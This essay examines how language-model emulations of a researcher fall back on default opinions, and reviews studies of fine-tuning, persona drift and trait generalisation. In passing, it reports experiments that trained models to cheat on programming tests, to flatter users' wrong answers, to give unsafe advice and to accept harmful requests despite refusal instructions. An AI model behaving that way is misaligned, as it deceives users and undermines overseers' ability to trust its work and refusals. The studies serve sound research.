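In Shi and Haupt's study, simulated philosophers sometimes gave the majority view of their profession and sometimes the view stereotypical of their specialism. An emulation can fall back on at least four other defaults, and they can lead to very different answers to the same question.

Suppose a researcher named Nadia writes about the mathematics of neural networks and belongs to a school of thought that favours strict regulation. Her corpus never mentions licensing AI developers, and the closest it comes is a complaint that her university's ethics board is slow. Her real position is 30 on a scale from 0 (firmly against licensing) to 100 (firmly in favour). All the scores are invented, and the averages for the public, the field and the school are the same as in the earlier licensing example.

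| Default | Answer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 65 | The average opinion of people at large |
| Field consensus | 50 | The average opinion of researchers |
| Stereotype of her school | 80 or more | What people in her school typically think, perhaps overstated |
| Assistant's trained opinion | 60 | A balanced answer with mild support for licensing |
| Exaggeration of her known views | 5 | A complaint about one board, turned into hostility to all regulation |
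| Refusal | None | A statement that her writings don't cover licensing |

The first two defaults are averages of real people's opinions, as is the third if the model doesn't overstate it, so falling back on them can be ordinary shrinkage. An assistant's opinions depend on how a developer trained it, so there is no statistical reason to expect Nadia to share them. The exaggerated answer may be the hardest to recognise as a mistake, because it sounds like her. Developers usually have to design a system to refuse. *DeepConnect* (2026), a system for finding research collaborators, gives GPT-5.1 the abstracts of a researcher's papers and instructs it to acknowledge when a topic is outside that person's documented expertise.

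### The best guess without any input

Research on much simpler models helps explain why neural networks have defaults at all. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on one kind of input and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar ones. The predictions usually moved toward a constant close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. This contradicted the common belief that networks behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs and make confident mistakes.

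Kang and colleagues call this guess the optimal constant solution. Suppose a network learns from *N* examples with correct answers *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, and *L*(*f*, *y*) is the penalty for answering *f* when the correct answer is *y*. The optimal constant solution is the single value of *f* that minimises the average penalty:

(1/*N*) × [*L*(*f*, *y*₁) + … + *L*(*f*, *y*ₙ)]

If the penalty is squared error, this value is the average answer in the training data. For a network that assigns probabilities to categories, it is the frequency of each category. If 30% of the training photographs show dogs, the network would give an unrecognisable picture a 30% chance of showing a dog. This is the shrinkage formula with zero weight on the individual evidence and the training data as the group.

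Five of the eight datasets contained photographs of objects or animals, and the other three contained skin lesions, faces and Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included clip art for a network trained on product photographs, and blurred faces for one trained on sharp faces. To measure unfamiliarity, Kang and colleagues trained a separate small model to distinguish the new inputs from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the original networks' predictions came to the constant.

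Each layer of a neural network multiplies the signals it receives by a set of weights and adds constants called biases, which are the same for every input. Training tunes the weights to a small number of signal patterns that are common in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs fit these patterns poorly, so the multiplication gives smaller numbers, and the signal fades further in later layers. The output then comes mostly from the biases. When Kang and colleagues calculated the output from the biases alone, it closely matched the optimal constant solution.

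They also found exceptions. Digit images altered to fool a network produced stronger signals than normal images, and the predictions moved away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages reverted to the constant when the faces were blurred, but when they were covered in speckled noise it guessed higher ages instead, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. GPT-5.1 may have relied on a similarly superficial cue when it matched philosophers of biology with the biological view of personal identity.

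Other networks don't revert. *Exactness at Inference* (2026), a theoretical paper, accepts the finding for networks with many inputs but describes others that continue their last trend in a straight line, however far the input is from the training data. It calls reversion to a constant the more dangerous failure in some respects, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling answer than an absurd one.

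These results are only a loose guide to emulations. The networks were small by today's standards, and each was trained for one narrow task, such as choosing a category or estimating an age. The only text model was DistilBERT, a compact model that sorted reviews. A question about licensing is familiar to a large language model, so there is no reason for the question's signal to fade, but the model lacks a connection between Nadia and the answer. The closest equivalent to an input-free guess is therefore the model's answer to the same question with Nadia left out.

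### How fine-tuning data set the guess

A language model's best blind guess could come from either pretraining or fine-tuning. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with Llama 2 7B. They argue that fine-tuning teaches a model to use its pretrained knowledge on examples where it has the relevant knowledge, and to learn what kind of answer is usual on examples where it doesn't. The model can't work out the right answer to those unfamiliar examples, but giving the usual kind of answer reduces its errors. It then gives that kind of answer to new questions that are unfamiliar.

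In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of a language model on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. For the first copy, the correct answers to both familiar and unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. For the second, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. Both copies did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's predictions approached an even split over all four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C. Nothing else about the training differed, so the answers to the unfamiliar questions must have set the default.

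Rewards can also set the default. Kang and colleagues trained the model to answer or abstain, giving 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options averaged −1.75 points. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but increasingly abstained when abstaining scored 0.

These were factual questions, but the same process could plausibly give an assistant its default on matters of opinion. If post-training rewards cautious, balanced answers whenever a model has no firm basis for a view, the model may give one for Nadia. Fine-tuning the model on her essays could replace that default with another. The passages that the pretrained model could not have predicted would affect it most, and if most of those attack received opinion, the emulation might learn to attack received opinion about licensing too, even though her own view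 of licensing may be conventional.

### A shared character behind every role

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that a model's default assistant character influences every other role it plays. Each role has its own "local" persona, but all roles share the default persona. If so, fine-tuning a model in a role close to the default should change the shared persona, and the trained behaviour should spread to other roles. Fine-tuning it in a distant role should change mostly the local persona, so the behaviour should stay in that role.

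Zhao and colleagues tested four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, endorsing users' wrong answers, and cheating on programming tests. A chatbot with a nerdy persona had begun to mention goblins in conversations where they were inappropriate after OpenAI rewarded it for creature metaphors. Zhao and colleagues trained each behaviour under 15 different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, in two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, which gave 120 fine-tuned models.

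For each one, they measured how narrowly the behaviour had generalised:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

For example, they trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It then did so in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts, a narrowness of 16.6 points. Before any fine-tuning, they also measured how far each prompt moved the model from its default persona. They ran 10,000 web texts through the model with and without the prompt, averaged its internal activity in each case, and calculated the distance between the two averages.

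Behaviours generalised more narrowly when the prompt was further from the default. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues caution that the correlation varies in strength between behaviours, so distance helps to rank prompts but not to predict how far a particular behaviour will spread.

Zhao and colleagues then used activation patching to look for the shared persona inside the models. While a fine-tuned model processed a question, they replaced its internal activity at one layer with that of the model before fine-tuning, either at the words of the system prompt or at the short marker that opens the assistant's reply. If this weakened the trained behaviour, the activity at that position had been contributing to it. Narrow behaviours depended more on the system prompt, and broad ones more on the marker, which is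 the same in every role. This fits the idea of a shared default, although they compared the positions systematically for only two of the behaviours.

Changing the distance directly gives better evidence. Before training a behaviour under a "playful mentor" prompt, Zhao and colleagues taught the model to answer ordinary web text under that prompt as it would by default. This cut the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they trained the model to cheat on programming tests, the narrowness was −0.1 points instead of 18.5, so the cheating spread fully to other prompts. The effect on goblins was much weaker, with narrowness falling from 61.9 to 51.3.

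Instructions can also fail to override a default. Zhao and colleagues trained a model, with no system prompt, to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted all of them. When told to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2%. The original model had accepted none.

If emulations work the same way, then "answer as Nadia" adds a local persona but leaves the shared one in place. Her corpus would shape the answers on topics it covers, and the assistant's opinions would have more influence on topics it doesn't. But Zhao and colleagues did not test this. They used prompts that described generic characters instead of real people, trained habits instead of opinions, and measured whether a habit spread between prompts, not whether a person's views carried over to new topics. They also leave open whether the relationship holds when the context comes from a document or a long conversation, which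 is how most emulations receive their corpus.

An emulated researcher may be especially likely to keep the assistant's opinions, because researcher and assistant are similar roles. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play 275 characters and recorded the models' internal activity for each one. In all three, the characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the default assistant. Ghosts and bards were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were near the other, along with the assistant itself. In Gemma 2 27B, researchers were among the characters closest to the assistant's end. Models playing roles of this kind typically still identified themselves as an AI, whereas an emulation is supposed to answer as the person.

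The traits closest to the assistant included calm, moderate and methodical in Gemma, and diplomatic in Llama 3.3 70B. In both models, "zealot" was among the roles least like the assistant. A mild, careful researcher may therefore be easier to emulate than one who argues fiercely for an unpopular position, although Lu and colleagues tested character types rather than particular people.

A model that plays a role well at first may not keep it up. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that models can drift significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation and eventually return to their default responses. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed three models told to be sarcastic or cold. Over many turns, the sarcastic ones became less adversarial and the cold ones became warmer, each moving toward its own model's usual manner. These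 changes in tone do not show that an emulated researcher's opinions would also drift, but answers late in a long conversation may be less faithful than early ones.

### How post-training narrows the default

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. Comparing it with the same model after assistant training shows how much of a default comes from that training.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) did this with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to participants' actual responses. Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained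 to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason.

However, the gap has grown over successive generations of the Qwen models, from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people. This fits Gwern's impression that newer models imitate him less well. It also suggests that newer models may still be able to imitate people and that post-training makes this ability harder to use.

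Binz and colleagues also told the models about each participant, including age, education and questionnaire results where these were available. This hardly changed the predictions, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. But many psychology experiments involve tasks like deciding whether a string of letters is a word, and there is less reason to expect personal details to help predict those responses than to help predict opinions.

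Post-training also makes the simulated people more alike. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, had ten open models choose colours to go with words and judge which animals or politicians were most similar. Models trained on human or AI preferences between answers generally produced less varied populations than base models or models trained only to follow instructions. The Gemma models were an exception when the researchers varied the temperature. Random, unrelated text in the prompt increased variety more than descriptions of different people did, which suggests that the personas had little effect.

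Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, traced the loss through successive stages of training. The models answered six World Values Survey questions on behalf of respondents in 12 countries, each described in about 60 words. The first four rows of the table follow one model, Llama 3.1 70B, through Tulu 3, a public post-training recipe. The last row adds training on other questions from the survey.

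| Stage | Spread of answers (human = 1) | Exactly correct | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 | 50.3% | 1.12 |
| Trained on example answers | 0.59 | 51.2% | 0.93 |
| Trained on preferences | 0.64 | 49.7% | 0.95 |
| Trained on checkable tasks | 0.60 | 50.6% | 0.93 |
| Trained on survey answers | 0.50 | 57.9% | 0.78 |

Half of the spread disappeared at the first stage of post-training. Much of the lost variety was probably worthless, though Ziaei describes the change as trading diversity for consensus. The base model varied more than people do, and it was right less often than the 52.6% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. Ziaei estimates that the best possible predictor working from these short descriptions would have only about 31% of the human spread. Most of the post-trained models were still above that, and their average error was lower than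 the base model's.

The narrowing also varied by country. The base model's spread was about the same for Western and non-Western countries, but after the survey training, the model kept 87% of the human spread for Great Britain and only 11% for Nigeria. The Nigerian figure is well below what the descriptions justified on average, so for Nigerians, at least, the model's answers did not reflect some of the differences in the descriptions.

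Further training can restore variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) fine-tuned four models on people's answers to three surveys, including the World Values Survey. With more than about 3,000 examples, all twelve combinations of model and survey came within 10% of the right amount of diversity on a typical question. The training method may explain why these results differ from Ziaei's. This study trained models to reproduce people's answers, so they could learn how common each answer was. Ziaei's survey training in the table used direct preference optimization, which also made Shi and Haupt's simulated philosophers more alike. Even with a group's variety restored, a model can still assign views to the wrong members.

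*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of the Olmo 3 model and found that the same training method affected diversity differently depending on the data used. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that ordinary statistical models also give answers that vary too little, so part of the narrowing comes from predicting individuals with limited information rather than from assistant training. In the same study, removing safety training from two language models left one with slightly more of the human variance (0.90, up from 0.85) and the other with much less (0.45, down from 0.67).

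### How post-training moves the default

A narrow default could still be centred on the average human opinion. One of Ziaei's questions was whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The survey-trained model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, as did GPT-4o, although Kenyans' average answer was 3.44. Ziaei concludes that the model had learned the socially desirable answer. But 1 was also the most common answer worldwide, so the result doesn't show whether the model fell back on the assistant's opinion or the majority's.

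Elections make the possible defaults easier to tell apart, because the majority's choice is known and differs from state to state. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, simulated American voters with personas at four levels of detail. The simplest contained only census data such as age, sex, race and state. For the others, a language model invented increasing amounts of detail, from occupation to political views to a full written portrait. Llama 3.1 70B's simulation of the 2024 election was closest to the real result with census data alone. As the model wrote more of each persona, the simulated voters shifted left, until the Democratic candidate won every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections shifted the same way, though the models had probably seen those results in training.

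The invented portraits were also unusually cheerful, full of words such as "love", "proud" and "community", with little about hardship. The direction of the political bias depends on the model, since one of those tested, Yi-34B, leaned right.

When an emulation of Nadia is built from a thin corpus, it is risky to add a model-written biography or summary of her outlook to the prompt. Where the corpus doesn't show her outlook, the model has to invent it, and its own default then appears in the prompt as if it were personal data.

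### From neutral to exaggerated

The default may change as the corpus grows. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) emulated 1,186 people who had posted about the 2024 US election on X. Each emulation replied to a post that the real person had replied to. Some emulations received only the person's political leaning, while others received the person's nickname, profile and a sample of earlier posts.

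Most models gave many neutral replies when told only a person's political leaning, but the larger Gemini model was often partisan even with little information. When DeepSeek emulated Republicans from their leaning alone, about 45% of its replies leaned Republican, and this rose to 95% when the prompt included the person's own posts. Including posts made DeepSeek worse at emulating people whose posts were neutral overall, as its share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The emulations also used more partisan hashtags and more toxic language than the real people.

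More personal data therefore replaced one error with another. The people in this study had all written about politics, so licensing is a harder case for Nadia's emulation than these replies were. Still, the results suggest that an emulation may be a bland assistant when the corpus is short and a caricature when it is long and opinionated. Someone who checked only for blandness would think the extra data had solved the problem.

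### How to tell the defaults apart

A single answer isn't enough to identify the default that produced it. If Nadia's emulation answers 65, it may be repeating the public's opinion or averaging the field's 50 and her school's 80. Running it many times would help, because a model that switches between the field's answer and the school's would give answers near 50 and 80, and rarely near 65.

A proper test would need many silent topics on which the candidates disagree. Before building the emulation, the researchers running the test would ask Nadia for her own answers and keep them out of the corpus. Surveys would supply the averages for the public, the field and her school. The same model, asked the same questions without a persona, would supply the assistant's opinion. To predict the exaggerated answer, independent readers could find her nearest known view and push it to the end of the scale.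 The analysis would then find the weights that best explain the emulation's answers across all the topics:

emulation's answer = constant + *b*₁ × public + *b*₂ × field + *b*₃ × school + *b*₄ × assistant + *b*₅ × exaggeration + *b*₆ × Nadia's real answer + error

A large *b*₂ would suggest that the emulation falls back on the field consensus, and a large *b*₄ that it falls back on the assistant. A large *b*₆ would mean the emulation had inferred some of her views from the rest of her writing instead of just falling back on a default. Refusals would need to be counted separately because they have no score.

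Twenty questions can be enough to tell whether an emulation defaults to the field consensus or to the assistant's opinion. If the two are 15 points apart on every question, and the emulation's answers scatter around its default with an SD of 20, a single answer is weak evidence. Over 20 questions, though, the emulation's average position between the two has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Separating all six candidate defaults would take more questions, especially if the field and the school usually agree.

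The weights could still mislead, because a model without a persona may be repeating what the public or the field thinks. Changing one thing at a time would give firmer evidence. If the testers used a model whose assistant gives different opinions, a default inherited from the assistant should change. If they kept the model and changed Nadia's stated field from machine learning to law, a default based on the field should change instead. Finding models that disagree may take some effort. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a study of 105 models, reviews earlier work in which different models' answers to creativity tests were much more alike than people's, and the models ranked values almost identically.

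No published study appears to have run a test like this on working researchers. Peng and colleagues ran a partial version on ordinary people by comparing twins with an empty persona, but this could not separate the assistant's opinions from ordinary shrinkage.

Two studies of simulated experts bear a little more directly on this question. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used models to label teaching strategies in tutoring transcripts. Their preliminary check found that agreement between labels depended more on which model produced them than on which expert the model was playing. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which simulated security professionals' survey answers, concludes that each simulated expert is a random sample from the model's own range of answers and cannot stand in for an individual. Both results suggest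 that the choice of model strongly influences what a simulated expert says. They do not show that this influence comes from the assistant's opinions, because two models could also differ in what they have learned about the field.

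## What fine-tuning on one person's writing carries to new topics

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it could in principle replace the model's default with something closer to the person. Whether it does depends on what the model learns from the person's writing that still applies to new topics.

Suppose a builder fine-tunes a model on everything Nadia has written, none of which mentions licensing, then asks it about licensing. The model might answer in her style, with short sentences and dry asides. It might show her broad traits, such as caution or a habit of disagreeing with colleagues. Or it might give her position, which is 30 out of 100. A user who wants to know what she thinks needs her position, but many of the best-known tests mainly measure style.

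The evidence that style carries over is good. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a small early model, from scratch on the works of each of eight authors. Each copy predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on authors' complete works and had it write new passages from a list of content details. Because the instructions specified the content, the training had to supply only the style.

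### The Dennett experiment

For *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 in March 2022 on 15 books and 269 articles, about three million tokens in total, by Daniel Dennett, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will. They then asked Dennett ten questions, which he answered briefly in writing, and collected four answers to each question from the model. They discarded answers that were too short and two that were unsuitable for other reasons, but did not select for quality.

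Participants saw five answers to a question and tried to pick Dennett's. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The 25 experts on his work picked correctly 51% of the time, below the 80% the researchers had predicted. Readers of a philosophy blog were right 48% of the time. Members of the public, who were asked instead to pick the answer written by a human philosopher, were right 24% of the time, which was not clearly better than guessing.

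The experts did better than the 51% suggests, because each question included four model answers alongside Dennett's. They chose Dennett's answer about four times as often as they chose each model answer, on average. Still, people who had read more than a thousand pages of Dennett often mistook answers from a model far weaker than today's for his.

The researchers asked the model about themes from across Dennett's work, such as consciousness, free will and God. The model composed new sentences, and its answers shared only 21 strings of six or more words with the training text, most of them stock phrases like "of course it begs the question". But new sentences can restate opinions already in the training text, and none of the ten questions was designed to test a topic that Dennett hadn't written about.

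The experts' choices are also a poor guide to whether the model got Dennett's opinions right. On two questions, more experts chose one of the model's answers than chose his. One was whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs, because they are not autonomous agents, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Five experts picked that answer. Eleven picked one of the model's answers, that some existing robots have beliefs and desires, which seemed to fit his early work better. Dennett later said he wished he had added that chess computers are agents of a very limited sort, with beliefs about the board.

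The other question was whether people have free will, and Dennett answered yes. Eleven experts preferred a model-generated answer that called the question huge and complex and said there are different types of freedom. Schwitzgebel and colleagues point out that this is a standard opening for compatibilists, who think freedom can exist even if physical forces determine everything we do. Dennett was a prominent compatibilist, so the answer sounded right. But almost any compatibilist could have given it, and it took no position.

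Correct choices could be equally uninformative. Experts did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, apparently because Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry" while the model mostly used their surnames. A better grasp of Dennett's opinions would not have helped the model on those questions.

In its worst answers, the model sounded like a philosopher but not like Dennett. For example, it called consciousness one of the universe's great unmeasured forces. Members of the public rated that answer 3.59 out of 5 for resemblance to a real philosopher, while experts rated it 1.20 for resemblance to Dennett. Experts gave an equally low rating to the model's answer that chimpanzees are very unlikely to suffer.

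Rating the quality of the output has a similar weakness. In *The Relic Condition*, Deng and Liu (2026) extracted rules of reasoning from two scholars' publications and gave them to a model as instructions, without fine-tuning. Senior academics rated the resulting peer reviews, supervision and lectures at or above senior lecturer level. But two excellent reviewers can disagree about a paper, so a high rating doesn't show that the scholar would have reached the same verdict.

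### Ten years of one person's messages

People who know someone well are harder to fool with an emulation of that person. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built five emulations of a volunteer from 72,652 private messages spanning about ten years, using the open model Qwen2.5-7B. One emulation used fine-tuning alone. Two left the model's weights unchanged and searched the archive for relevant messages, one by ordinary retrieval and the other through a structured memory. The last two each combined fine-tuning with one of these search methods.

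The volunteer and the emulations answered 30 everyday questions and 30 about opinions and preferences. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the answers by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. They ranked the real answer first more often than any emulation's. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, preferred the answers from one of the untuned emulations to the real ones.

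Among the emulations, those that combined fine-tuning with retrieval did best with acquaintances, beating fine-tuning alone in 61% of comparisons and retrieval alone in 69%. Fine-tuning mostly improved everyday conversation, where tone and brevity matter, while retrieval from the archive helped more with opinions.

One question was whether the volunteer preferred the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of small ones, and the volunteer's real answer was big cities. The emulation that relied on fine-tuning alone replied that it was a tough one and that both had their appeal, then asked what the other person thought. It had learned a casual voice from ten years of messages, but it still gave a noncommittal answer typical of an AI assistant. The emulation that combined fine-tuning with memory gave a clear preference for leaving small cities, and acquaintances ranked that answer highest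 among the emulations' answers.

The advantage of searching the archive suggests that it contained many of the opinions, at least indirectly. Guo and colleagues did not separate questions answered in the messages from the rest, so their results don't show how any of the methods performed on topics the messages didn't cover. The study also involved only one volunteer and a small model.

Two similar experiments are hard to interpret because participants judged only who was writing, not whether the emulation gave the answers the real person would give. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) found that participants believed they were talking to the real person in 44% of conversations with fine-tuned models that had a memory, compared with 25% for the best method based on prompting. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) used retrieval and prompting, without fine-tuning,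 to imitate one of its authors. Friends and colleagues chatted with the author and the emulation together and identified the author in 13 of 20 rounds, too few rounds to distinguish the result from guessing. The game uses topics that a message archive is unlikely to cover, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, but nobody checks whether the emulation's rescue plan is the one the author would have proposed.

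### Broad traits

Some dispositions carry over to new subjects. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday situations. GPT-4o wrote the reactions to reflect one of six beliefs, and a filter removed any that named the belief or explained the speaker's thinking. Training on the remaining reactions could still instil the belief.

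In *Personality Latents*, Cho and Cheong (2026) kept a language model's weights fixed and trained a short list of numbers for each person, which made the model better at predicting that person's posts. They asked the model questions on other subjects, such as how it felt about a cancelled plan, and used a separate program to estimate personality from the answers. For 120 people who had reported their Myers–Briggs personality type, the estimates scored 0.754, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With a different person's numbers, the score fell to 0.499. The method worked much less well on two other collections of writing, which measured personality on different scales. The program had learned to recognise personality from how people write, so some of what it detected may have been style.

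The most precise results on transfer come from Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. They use "persona generalization" for a trait that a model learns in one subject area and then shows in others. They fine-tuned five open models on answers that showed a trait in one area, such as unsafe medical advice, and measured how often the models showed it there and elsewhere, for example in advice on home repairs. For each pair of areas, the two rates roughly followed a straight line after a probit transform:

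Φ⁻¹(rate in the new area) ≈ *α* + *β* × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained area)

Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The intercept *α* gives the rate in the new area when the rate in the trained area is 50%, and the slope *β* describes how quickly the trait spreads as the model learns it more thoroughly. For example, a trained rate of 90% becomes 1.28. With an intercept of −0.5 and a slope of 0.6, the formula gives 0.6 × 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.27, which converts back to a rate of 61% in the new area. The table adds other rates and a smaller slope with the same intercept.

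| Rate in the trained area | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.6 | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 61% | 51% |
| 99% | 81% | 67% |

Models of different sizes and families fell near the same line for a given pair of areas. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual safeguards against overfitting mostly moved a model along the line, so a builder could reduce the trait's spread only by teaching the trait less thoroughly. Mukherjee and colleagues tested the line on unfamiliar models by fitting it to all but one model and predicting the one left out. The predictions typically explained 94% of the variance for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), but only 67% for unsafe advice. OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16 on a pair of areas where the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

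When the researchers trained only three neighbouring layers at a time, the slope for unsafe advice depended on which layers they chose. For models trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 with the first three layers and 0.37 with the last three. The last three layers gave a lower slope in all ten pairs of areas. Sycophancy, by contrast, was about as common in new areas as in the trained one, whichever layers they trained.

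They tested only unsafe advice and sycophancy. If caution spreads in a similar way, training the early layers on Nadia's papers might carry her caution to other topics. But the training answers in these experiments were written to display one trait, whereas a researcher's papers are cautious in some places and bold in others. Zhao and colleagues found that habits spread less from roles far from the default assistant, which suggests that the role in the training prompt could matter too.

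### Why the right traits can give the wrong opinions

Suppose Nadia rejects the field's view on 30% of questions, and training reproduces that rate exactly but gives her emulation no information about which questions those are. The two will both dissent on 9% of questions and both accept the field's view on 49%, so they will agree about whether to dissent 58% of the time. An emulation that never dissented would agree with her 70% of the time. Giving the emulation her contrarianism without her reasons therefore makes its predictions worse, although a reader would probably find the contrarian version more like her.

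A trait might still help if it came with some information about where to apply it. For example, a cautious researcher would probably oppose releasing a dangerous model, but it is less clear whether they would support licensing developers, since licensing might prevent accidents or concentrate power.

Fine-tuning a model on views about one topic can also shift it toward the views that usually accompany them on other topics. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with measured, factually defensible answers. Right-leaning answers moved the model right on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, and left-leaning answers moved it left, though none of these topics was in the training data. Its opinions on subjects like jigsaw puzzles hardly changed. Putting five of the examples in a prompt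 had a smaller effect in the same direction.

The model seems to have inferred what kind of person would give such answers and filled in that person's other opinions. This also happened when the training data were about music. After training on the tastes of a conservative country-music fan, the model gave extreme answers to open questions about social groups in 51% of samples, compared with none before. Training on the tastes of a classical-music snob had less consistent effects and moved the model left on the environment. Graham and colleagues suggest that a snobbish music professor is not clearly associated with right-wing politics.

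Fine-tuning on data that hints only weakly at a person's politics may not give a model a matching set of political views. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), models trained to prefer coastal or southern teams did not become liberal or conservative, respectively. Both became less settled in their answers to nine political questions, and they gave similar answers.

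Research on the inside of models is consistent with the idea that political stances shift as a package. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some neurons influence a model's political stance across many topics, while others influence it on a single topic. Suppressing 5% of the neurons during fine-tuning prevented much of the spread from one topic to others.

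If a researcher's opinions go together in the usual way, the package of opinions typical of their school would often be correct, so a test on such researchers would make fine-tuning look successful. But Nadia's position on licensing is 30, while the average in her school is 80. If her writing on neural networks reveals her school, fine-tuning could move the emulation's answer on licensing toward 80.

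### What fine-tuning did to digital twins

The digital twins are a direct test of whether fine-tuning helps a model predict particular opinions. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reproduce panel members' earlier answers before it predicted their answers in the mega-study. Toubia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 500 people's records for Twin-2K-500. Ahn and colleagues compared both fine-tuned models with their untuned versions. The first row of the table concerns the person-by-item signal, the stable part of an opinion that is specific to one question.

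| | Mega-study, untuned | Mega-study, fine-tuned | Twin-2K-500, untuned | Twin-2K-500, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-by-item signal recovered (points) | 4.31 | 1.71 | 5.67 | 0.52 |
| Correlation with human item means | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Average error in item means (points) | 8.6 | 20.3 | 11.5 | 11.8 |

Fine-tuning removed more than half of the question-specific signal in one dataset and about nine tenths of it in the other. It also made the twins worse at predicting the average answer. In the mega-study, the spread of their answers rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, so the simulated panel's variety became much more realistic, but the twins resembled their own human counterparts less. At that spread, calibration would require a correlation of 0.93 with people's answers, but recovering 1.71 points of signal corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.13.

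Some of this may reflect poor training rather than a limit on what fine-tuning can do. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was worse at following instructions than the original, and average errors of 20 points suggest that something more general went wrong. The training for Twin-2K-500 was light, and its developers don't report which loss function they used.

Training on SocSci210 clearly works. Its developers held back 40 of the 210 experiments for testing and trained two versions of their model, one to reproduce people's answers and one by direct preference optimization. Ahn and colleagues calculated the de-meaned R-squared of both versions and of GPT-4o mini, which had no training on any of the experiments.

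| Model | Experiments used in training | Held-out experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to reproduce answers | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| Trained on preferences | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o mini, untuned | 1.50% | 1.77% |

The first version learned a good deal about how people differed in the experiments it was trained on, but almost none of it helped with new ones. The new experiments do not seem to have been harder, since GPT-4o mini did about equally well on both sets. Performance dropped less with preference training, but the model still scored only about as well on new experiments as one with no such training.

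### One model for each person

All of these models learned from many people at once. A model trained on hundreds of records uses the same weights for everyone, so it might learn mainly what those people have in common. Fine-tuning on a single researcher's work avoids that problem. The researcher's corpus may also contain millions of words of argument, whereas a panel member's record consists mostly of ticked boxes. If fine-tuning taught the model how the researcher reasons, the model could apply that reasoning to licensing.

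If every training example comes from Nadia, nothing in the training separates her views from the conventions of her field, and the model can improve its predictions by learning about machine-learning papers in general. Cho and Cheong had to guard against a similar problem even with many authors, because training a model only to predict people's posts could have produced one generic adjustment for everybody. They added a penalty that applied unless the model predicted each person's writing better with that person's numbers than with someone else's.

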